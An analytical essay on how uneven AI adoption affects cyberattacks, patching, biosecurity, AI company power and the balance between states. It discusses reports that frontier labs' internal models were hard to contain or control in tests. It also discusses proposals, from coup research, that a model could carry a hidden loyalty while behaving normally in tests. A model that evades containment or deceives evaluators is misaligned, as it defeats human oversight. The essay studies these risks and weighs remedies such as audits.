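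It is still disputed whether defenders were good or lucky in October, and in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker credits both the early fixes for large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Defenders can repeat the early fixes next time, but exploiting such flaws will probably get easier as AI improves. The security company Trail of Bits has already built a version of the attack that reportedly works on normally configured servers, but has not released it.

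### Late with AI or late with the patch

None of these accounts shows whether the victims used AI, so we can't conclude that they were late adopters. The PaperCut victims had failed to install a fix within about five days, and a school that had given every teacher a chatbot could still have been among them. The attack affected only copies of PaperCut that customers ran on their own servers, so a school that avoided AI entirely would have been safe if it used the cloud version.

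Schools and other educational institutions accounted for 204 of the 440 systems, or 46 percent, and health care for only 8. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys the software, and the counts alone don't show that hospitals patch faster than schools. Comparing the sectors would require knowing how many systems each had and how many were still unpatched on September 1. If 46 percent of all PaperCut systems were in education, schools would have been no slower to patch than other sectors overall.

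The compromised firewalls seem to have been running outdated software, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Their maker, Palo Alto Networks, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. One of the company's spring releases contained over five times as many patches as usual, which Anthropic presented as a sign of progress. So a supplier can be among the first to adopt AI while its customers remain exposed, because they decide when to update.

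Faster suppliers can even make their customers' problem worse. Suppose a hospital's technician can test and install 20 patches a month, which is as many as its suppliers release. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they start releasing 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month. The hospital can limit the damage by installing the most urgent patches first, but urgency is hard to judge, since the PHP bugs had seemed harmless for two years. A security executive told Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, that AI can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

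The public evidence on how quickly organizations patch is mostly impressionistic. Good data on patching times by organization size and sector would settle much of this question. Alspach reports that many companies take weeks or months to install a patch and that progress since April has varied greatly between organizations. The consulting firm Accenture says that about 80 percent of its clients' early questions were about patching faster, and that a similar share of clients now want to rethink their whole approach, for example by continually checking which of their systems an attacker could reach. Accenture's clients can afford a consulting firm, so they are not very representative of organizations such as schools with one technician.

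Some defenders in the tail will never patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A device whose maker no longer supports it may never get a fix, so the owner has to replace it. AI would help such owners mainly by finding devices they have forgotten.

### Biology is slower on both sides

Biological attacks and defences both involve physical work, so the comparison with software is only partly useful. A hacker can point hundreds of agents at hundreds of networks and learn within seconds which attempts worked. Someone working with living material may wait days or weeks to find out that an experiment failed, and may not know why. Hackers can adopt AI early because they can tolerate errors, but that tolerance is much smaller in biological work.

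Studies of novices suggest that AI's help in the laboratory was limited in 2025, though perhaps not negligible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that summer. About 5 percent of those with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The results don't rule out a moderate benefit, and today's models are far more capable than the ones used in the trial.

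A small benefit to each novice could also matter if very many people had access. For the earlier calculation about users of a dangerous model, the trial provides evidence about the share of attackers with the necessary skill, but not about how many people would try or what AI does for someone who already has laboratory training.

Defences such as vaccines spread more slowly than software fixes, for reasons that better AI can only partly remove. A software fix is information, so its maker can copy it to millions of machines in an hour at almost no cost. A vaccine needs trials in people, factories, refrigerated transport and the consent of each person who takes it. Regulators authorized the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received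 a dose.

Screening synthetic DNA orders can protect everyone without each person having to adopt anything, but it requires suppliers to take part. If nine in ten suppliers screen their customers, a determined buyer will look for the one that doesn't. Governments can require screening by law, but passing and enforcing such laws in many countries takes years. A project like Glasswing could speed up vaccine design and the detection of dangerous orders by giving vaccine developers and screening companies early access to better models, but it would do much less to speed up vaccine manufacturing, clinical trials or screening laws.

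### What threat models should change

Many threat models start from the number of capable attackers. The PaperCut campaign is a reason to add the number of targets that each attacker can handle, because one person or small group reached 395 organizations in about two days. If E organizations are exposed and the attacker can work through C of them before they patch, the number of victims is at most

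min(C, E).

Suppose the attacker succeeds against every exposed organization it tries:

| | Attacker can handle 20 targets | Attacker can handle 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 organizations exposed | 20 victims | 1,000 victims |
| 500 organizations exposed | 20 victims | 500 victims |

When attackers did everything by hand, a slow organization could escape harm because attackers had time for only a few of those exposed. In the first column, with 1,000 organizations exposed, each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a victim if attackers work by hand, but all of them become victims if attackers use AI agents. Faster patching also becomes more valuable with AI agents, since halving the number of exposed organizations then halves the number of victims instead of leaving it unchanged. The PaperCut attacker was between these two cases, able to break into nearly 400 organizations but not,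 or not yet, to follow up on most of them. A model should therefore use separate limits for how many organizations attackers can break into and how many they can seriously harm afterwards.

The time to exploit a flaw is the delay before an attacker starts plus the time the work takes. For PaperCut, the delay was about four days and the work took under four hours. Making the AI ten times faster would have brought the first break-in forward by only three and a half hours. An attacker whose agents watched for new advisories and began at once could have saved about four days with the same model. GreyNoise says the interval between disclosure and exploitation has already fallen from days to minutes, which would be possible only if some attackers start almost immediately. Exploitation can also begin before disclosure, as Amazon's finding of October 17 suggests, and then even immediate patching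 comes too late to prevent the first attacks.

Finally, risk models should use the full spread of response times instead of an average patching time. As in the earlier example of two patching schedules, what matters is the share of organizations still exposed when the attack comes. That example counted each additional day of exposure as additional harm, but the firewall campaign shows that a single day can be enough to let an attacker in. An owner who patched on October 29, the US government's deadline for its agencies, would have closed the flaw but not removed an attacker who had broken in on October 23 and left a way back.

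For each sector, a modeller would want at least the shares of systems still unpatched after one day, four days and a month, and the share that nobody will ever patch. Software makers whose products check for updates already have much of this information. PaperCut's maker, for example, may be able to work out how many schools, hospitals and companies had installed its fix by the morning of September 1. If it published those numbers, readers would learn more about who is falling behind than they would from another survey of how many use AI.

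## Does early adoption give AI companies lasting power?

AI companies use AI more heavily than any hospital or gang does, and they get the best models first. People often conflate using AI more than others, gaining an advantage from it, and turning that advantage into power that nobody else can check. Lasting power requires all three. A company could automate most of its research without pulling ahead of its rivals, and even a company far ahead could still have to obey court orders, pay its suppliers and keep its staff from quitting.

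### How much of its own work Anthropic gives to Claude

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code that engineers added to the company's software in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding tool. This share is a poor measure of how much work Claude saved. If an engineer writes 100 lines by hand and Claude adds 900 lines of tests that nobody needed, Claude's share is 90 percent even though it saved the engineer no work.

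The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the more than fivefold increase between them almost certainly overstates how much more useful the engineers became.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic borrowed a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into over sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. At level 5, AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise.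 Anthropic then took these steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation.

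No task reached level 5, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

Claude graded Claude, which is an obvious weakness. The rise since February is more informative than the 26 percent figure if the grader applied the same standard to both months. The result also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If a project consists of nine routine experiments and one decision about what to study next, Claude could lead 90 percent of the tasks while people still set the whole direction. Claude seems to be improving at such decisions, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

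### From more AI to faster research

Writing code faster speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. In October 2025, an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate using the eightfold increase in lines of code at Anthropic. If each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. That assumption is doubtful, however. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

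Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still wait for experiments that need computing power. Estimates of this effect differ widely. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that about a fivefold gain would be enough, and interpreted the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying about eightfold. To compare the three, suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of sᵃ when people work s times as fast. Each estimate then determines a, and the last column shows how much a fourfold gain would speed up progress.

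| Source of the estimate | Gain needed to double the pace | Pace with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 times | 1.6 |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 1.8 |

METR tried to measure the pace more directly by having a small team spend 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. This finding fits the lower rows of the table better than it fits Anthropic's own estimate, unless productivity rose enormously in the meantime.

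The estimate is rough: it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, the estimate is the best evidence so far that a company can gain an advantage by using its own AI heavily, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

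How much this widens the company's lead depends on its rivals. If a company with a three-month lead doubles its pace while its closest rival continues at the old one, it makes two years' worth of progress in a year while the rival makes one. Its lead grows to 15 months, measured at the old pace. If the rival doubles its pace too, the lead stays at three months' worth of progress, which the rival can now cover in six weeks. An AI company that uses more AI than a hospital does therefore doesn't gain on a competitor that uses just as much.

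### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can release its strongest models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

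Unreleased models can also hide an acceleration from outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Under an internal-only policy, a developer would keep exclusive use of its model permanently, rather than for months as in *AI 2027*. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the developer could still use the model for research, which is the source of its advantage. The developer would lose sales, so the policy is easier to maintain for a company that already earns enough from older models or has a government willing to pay.

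Exclusive use also covers how much AI a company can run. Releasing a model to everyone doesn't let them all run the same number of copies. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public.

### Why a lead could grow

In its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD finds lively competition among AI model developers but expects the risks to competition to intensify. Several of those risks are feedback loops, in which an early lead gives a company the means to extend it.

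Two feedback loops could help AI companies turn an early lead into lasting power. Companies can use AI in AI research, which can produce better AI for further research. Customers' use of a model also produces data that can improve the next one, which then attracts more customers. Neither loop is certain to keep accelerating. Research may become harder as the easy ideas run out, and a rival with fewer customers may get by on data it buys or generates.

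Computing power may be the more durable advantage because it takes money and years to build. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and will spend $660 billion in 2026, according to a forecast that the OECD cites. Automated research could make computing power matter more. In an Anthropic scenario that The Decoder describes, AI systems fully take over their own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. Talented researchers can leave for a competitor or start their own company, as many have. If AI systems did the research, a competitor couldn't catch up by hiring these people and would need chips instead.

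A developer can extend its advantage to chosen partners by giving them early access. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models may favour large companies in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. Several such companies were launch partners in Project Glasswing. There were good defensive reasons for choosing them, but a smaller competitor without access had to wait to find the flaws in its own products.

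The companies that benefit most from AI may not be the ones that use it most. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The large listed American companies each operated in about two of these layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. They also took part in nearly 70 percent of recent investment deals in the market for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but are only minor sellers of computing power and cloud services. They have to buy much of what they need from larger companies, some of which also compete with them.

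AI developers depend on a few suppliers for chips and cloud computing. According to 2023 figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. A developer could have the most capable AI and still depend on a supplier's prices and delivery dates. This dependence limits the developer's power but does little to spread power widely, because the supplier is an even larger company.

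### Why a lead could shrink

A given AI capability gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A task that costs $1,000 today would then cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The OECD's price index fell more slowly, by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. At that rate, the same task would cost about $490 after one year and $240 after two. The OECD index tracks quality-adjusted prices per token across many models. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, and presumably assumes that buyers switch to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. A small hospital that never changes its supplier may see its costs fall at a rate closer to the OECD's.

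Today's advantage soon becomes affordable to others, although Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader also gains from falling costs. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, as Wildeford guesses, someone with one ten-thousandth of a company's computing budget will have to wait about 3.6 years to do as much work at today's level of performance as the company can do now (13^3.6 ≈ 10,000). By then the company will have reached a higher level of performance.

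Open-weight models limit how long any level of performance stays exclusive. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, they lagged the leading models by six to ten months for most of 2025 and now lag by four to seven, so they seem to be catching up.

Followers may not be catching up even when their lag in months shrinks, because the capability gap also depends on the pace of progress. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days for the length of tasks that models can handle, an eight-month lag means that the leader's models can handle tasks 2.4 times as long. With the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag means tasks 3.2 times as long. The lag can therefore shrink while the capability gap grows. These ratios combine METR's doubling times for software tasks with lags measured on other tests, so they illustrate how the two trends interact and don't estimate the actual gap.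 The lags also compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, so the lag behind the best internal models is longer.

Competition among AI developers is stronger evidence against a lasting lead. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks the models that offer the best performance for their price. The number of developers with such a model has risen from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays in this group for only a few months. If early use of AI had already given one company a lead that others couldn't overcome, their models would not keep displacing its own.

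The OECD's count of eight competitors on price and quality has two limitations. A developer can join the group by selling a mediocre model very cheaply, so the count doesn't mean that eight developers compete to build the best models. It also covers only models on the market, so a company that withdrew its best models for internal use might appear to be losing ground.

Early competition is also common in industries that later become concentrated. Frost and colleagues cite research describing innovative industries that begin with intense competition to win the market and then lose many of their firms. The OECD points to search engines and social media as precedents. Current figures don't rule out AI becoming concentrated in the same way, and a fall in funding could start the process by forcing out the developers that depend most on new investment.

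### How an advantage could become unchecked power

A temporary lead can have permanent consequences. Suppose a company's models are six months ahead of everyone else's. Dominating the insurance industry might take it five years, so rivals would catch up long before it succeeded, but it might need the lead for only a few weeks to take control of a government. Cheaper AI and open-weight models help rivals catch up, so they protect much better against a monopoly than against a coup.

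Like Stix and colleagues, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup has traditionally needed. They describe three ways this could happen.

A leader could have AI systems built to be loyal to one person. For example, a president could insist that the army's AI put presidential orders above the law. The AI would then obey an order to arrest members of parliament, which human officers might refuse. The president could openly present this loyalty as an ordinary chain of command, and use a military rival's rapid progress as an excuse to skip the legal safeguards.

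An executive or a few engineers could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and daily work but help them take power when they had a chance. Armies, ministries and companies could all adopt it without knowing about the loyalty. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so the plotters would have to insert it only once.

A few people might get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They wouldn't need to corrupt other people's systems because their own could outmatch them. Davidson and colleagues expect this danger to rise sharply if AI takes over AI research, since the leading project could then widen its lead.

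These mechanisms depend on uneven adoption to different degrees:

| Mechanism | What it requires | If everyone used AI equally |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | AI has replaced soldiers and officials | Still possible, because the state itself uses AI heavily |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone can alter a widely used model unnoticed | Still possible, though capable auditors would make it harder |
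| Exclusive access | A few people have far better AI than everyone else | Mostly disappears |

The first of these requires deep adoption by the state, but not a lead in AI. A government two years behind the frontier could do it if its old models were good enough to run a police force. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about rulers who no longer need their citizens' cooperation, but they describe this happening gradually rather than through a deliberate plot.

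Hidden loyalties spread further as adoption spreads, especially if many institutions buy from one supplier. They also depend on a kind of unevenness, because the people who build a model must be better at hiding something than anyone else is at finding it. As Claude takes on more of the research at Anthropic, fewer people may understand in detail how each new model was made. But plotters would also have to get past the AI systems doing the work, which might notice the tampering and report it.

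Davidson and colleagues therefore propose different remedies. Developers can train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Independent auditors can look for hidden loyalties. Armed forces can buy from several suppliers, and developers can share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups instead of a single office.

Buying from several suppliers can make a coup through hidden loyalties in AI models much less likely. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty. If an army relies on one supplier, the chance that a hidden loyalty could enable a coup is also 5 percent. If it divides its systems among three independent suppliers, and a coup needs control of two of the three, the chance falls to 0.7 percent (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). It would be even lower if the models were loyal to different people. It would be much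 higher if all three suppliers had built on the same underlying model, or if the loyalty was to the president who placed the order.

No one has carried out such a coup, so estimates of its likelihood rest on judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe and, on average, gave it a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies take practical steps to prevent it. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as authoritarian lock-in, so the figure isn't the probability of a coup. The paper describes the percentages as summaries of belief, which small changes in the definitions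 could shift. They do show that worry about concentrated power extends well beyond a few scenario writers.

### What could stop a company

Sceptics can reply that companies don't have armies. A government can arrest executives, seize data centres or cut off their electricity, and the US government has already used milder measures. In 2026, it banned access to Mythos for a few weeks, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had to fight that designation in court, which a company with unchecked power would not have needed to do. This is a strong argument against the idea that early adoption has already made AI companies ungovernable.

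The argument is weaker when applied to the future, because the government has to know what it is dealing with. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been accurate, but it left readers with a less worrying impression than the full analysis would have.

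The difference matters because companies tie safety measures to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR could find this out because Anthropic gave it access, which a company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since helping rivals go faster could make everyone less safe. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

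Employees are another check. A plot needs people who know how to train the models, and the Axios report shows that staff at both companies talk to journalists when they are alarmed. This check is strongest while research needs many people. If Claude led most of the work instead of a quarter of it, a small group could do more without telling colleagues, and employees who objected would have less influence by refusing to work. The company would still employ lawyers, accountants and security guards, but few of them would recognize a hidden loyalty in a model.

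Rival developers could also check one another, as Lifland suggests in discussing a close race. This could guard against one company having exclusive access to advanced AI, provided the rivals have comparable systems. Confirming that would require comparing their internal models. Competition would not prevent a head of state from ordering loyal systems from all of them.

Some companies want limits on themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and days later the company published the measurements that include the 26 percent figure. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wanted to let other developers measure the same things, so that a coordinated slowdown becomes practical. The measurements also cover how a company divides its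 computing power, which Anthropic considers one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. A company that meant to use a secret lead to take power would be unlikely to propose this. But we can infer little from Anthropic's intentions about those of other developers, or about who will run Anthropic in five years.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could warn others about a dangerous lead before the company released anything. A court or legislature might need comparable AI of its own to resist someone already abusing that lead, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to share capabilities as well as information.

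## Does uneven adoption shift power between states?

Two theories in political science give reasons to doubt that AI will make one country the single winner, as some leaders expect. Vladimir Putin, for example, predicted in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", a remark quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018). Both theories hold that how a country uses a technology matters more than who invents it, but one is about whole economies and the other is about armed forces.

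### Spreading a technology through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and which almost every industry can use. According to the Elliott School's summary of his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding asks why some states were better than others at adapting these technologies and using them at scale. He argues that most of the gains come decades after a technology is invented, from many industries at once, and go to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use it throughout the economy. The usual explanation of how technology changes the balance of power is instead that a country invents something first, dominates the new industry and grows rich from it.

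Ding's cases include the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals and had stronger science, but American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Ding credits this broad base, more than any single invention, for the United States overtaking Britain. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend the argument to armed forces. They expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad and slow, and to favour countries with strong civilian industry to draw on.

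The theory implies that a country whose factories, hospitals and banks all use good AI models well will gain more than one that builds the best model and uses it in a few places. In the book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China because it was more likely to spread computer scientists and AI specialists through its economy, while China concentrated on a few leading industries.

The theory is weakest on timing. If AI companies' own use of AI leads to a rapid takeoff, the inventing country's lead could decide the balance of power before hospitals and other slow adopters in any country have caught up.

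### What an armed force has to change

Michael Horowitz argued in a 2010 book on the spread of military power that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. Adopting it takes less money when the technology also has commercial uses. The organizational change can be harder, since a force may have to retrain its people, change whom it promotes and give up what it does best. In his theory, expensive and disruptive innovations spread slowly, so the few states that manage to adopt them keep their advantage, while cheap ones that fit existing habits spread quickly and give the first adopter little advantage.

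The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it first used carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Money alone wasn't enough to copy them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

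Horowitz describes two possible futures for military AI. If it grows out of commercial AI, many countries can follow quickly, so leads are short, and armies may compete by fielding large numbers of cheap systems. If the most important uses, such as software that coordinates an entire battle, have no civilian counterpart, they will be harder to copy, and early adopters could gain a lasting advantage. Competition would then be mainly among the United States, China and Russia. The leading power would have the most to lose, because a force that believes it is ahead has little reason to reorganize.

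Organizational capacity is hard to measure in advance, which makes the theory less useful for forecasting. Horowitz also applied it to terrorist groups, using a group's age to represent its rigidity. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. The choice makes little difference for the American armed forces, which are both old and large, but the two measures would give opposite results for a young, very large drone force.

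### Users, factories and chips

National rates of AI use are a poor test of either theory. In early 2026, Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first and the United States 21st by the share of people using AI, but the United States is the stronger power and has more than ten times as many users. Ding's theory also needs a different measure, because students who ask a chatbot for help with essays count as users but do little for industrial output.

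Even the number of AI users in China is disputed. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States used AI in early 2025. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36.5 percent of the whole population. Whether China was well behind the United States or ahead of it therefore depends on which figure for China is used.

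The Chinese government is pursuing roughly the strategy that Ding's theory recommends. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Shallow use, such as a chatbot on a factory's website, might meet these targets. Good evidence on results would come from comparing changes in output, defects and downtime at factories that adopted AI with changes at similar factories that didn't.

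Computing power for AI is much more concentrated among countries than AI use is. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled a dataset in which the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China 15 percent. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and is probably missing secretive owners. They still matter because computing power limits how intensively a country can use AI. A country with few chips can give its whole population a cheap chatbot, but it can't run millions of agents around the clock.

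### How far armed forces have adopted AI

Horowitz's theory fits the American experience fairly well so far. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was easy to accept because it threatened no pilot's career. The Navy tested an autonomous jet, the X-47B, that could take off from and land on a carrier, but it then funded a drone to refuel crewed aircraft rather than an armed, stealthy successor to the X-47B.

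The same pattern held as adoption sped up. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December, it opened a chatbot service to about three million military and civilian staff. These steps mostly provided access, and office work is the easiest place to begin. But the defense secretary later allowed six months for replacing Anthropic's models, which suggests that some uses had already become hard to give up. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, were revisiting their earlier work on the nuclear risks of AI as armed forces built AI into more of their systems.

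Ukraine has gone further with less money. Some of its attack drones use AI to steer themselves at the end of a flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that this can raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. The drones are cheap, and the units that fly them are new, so they have no established way of fighting to protect. A country at war, like a criminal gang, also has a reason to tolerate failures.

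Hacking tools require even less of an organization. In autumn 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. Horowitz's theory would predict that such tools spread quickly and give little lasting advantage to whichever state builds the best ones.

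### Relying on another country's models

Norway and Ireland rank third and fourth in the world in AI use, but neither has a frontier developer. Such countries get many of the economic benefits of AI without paying to develop models, but a foreign company or government can affect their supply of models. The United States has frontier developers, but it now worries about dependence too, because American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models.

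The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models on November 20, 2026. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairs said companies use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

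The chairs compare this to Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairs think AI models could be harder to remove, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one, and it may end up inside other products without a trace of its origin.

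Ding's theory suggests a less gloomy reading. If the gains from a technology go mainly to those who use it widely, then the American economy benefits from Chinese research when Airbnb uses Qwen. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. The chairs also say that Chinese developers made much of their progress by using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train on them. If so, Chinese developers also depend on American companies, and would find it harder to keep up if those companies stopped the practice.

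A supplier's power over its users depends on how they get the model. The owner of a closed model can cut users off overnight, as the US government forced Anthropic to do in June 2026. Users of an open-weight model can keep running it but may not get the next one. The chairs say that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The table compares two countries that lose their supply. It assumes a six-month lag for open-weight models and METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks that models can complete.

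| How much longer the frontier model's tasks are | Before the cutoff | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that used closed models and falls back on open-weight ones | same length | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Country that used open-weight models and gets no new ones | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The closed-model country suffers a sudden shock, while the open-weight country has time to find another supplier before the loss becomes serious. Open-weight dependence is therefore less useful as a threat in a crisis lasting a few weeks, but hidden flaws are still a danger. The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and a country that had put one into its power grid or banks would be exposed from the first day.

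Banning the models would protect against such flaws, but small firms would lose a cheap option. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have companies keep a list of the AI components in their products, and build up American open-weight models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Warnings may not work much better than they did with Huawei unless there is a good alternative at a similar price.

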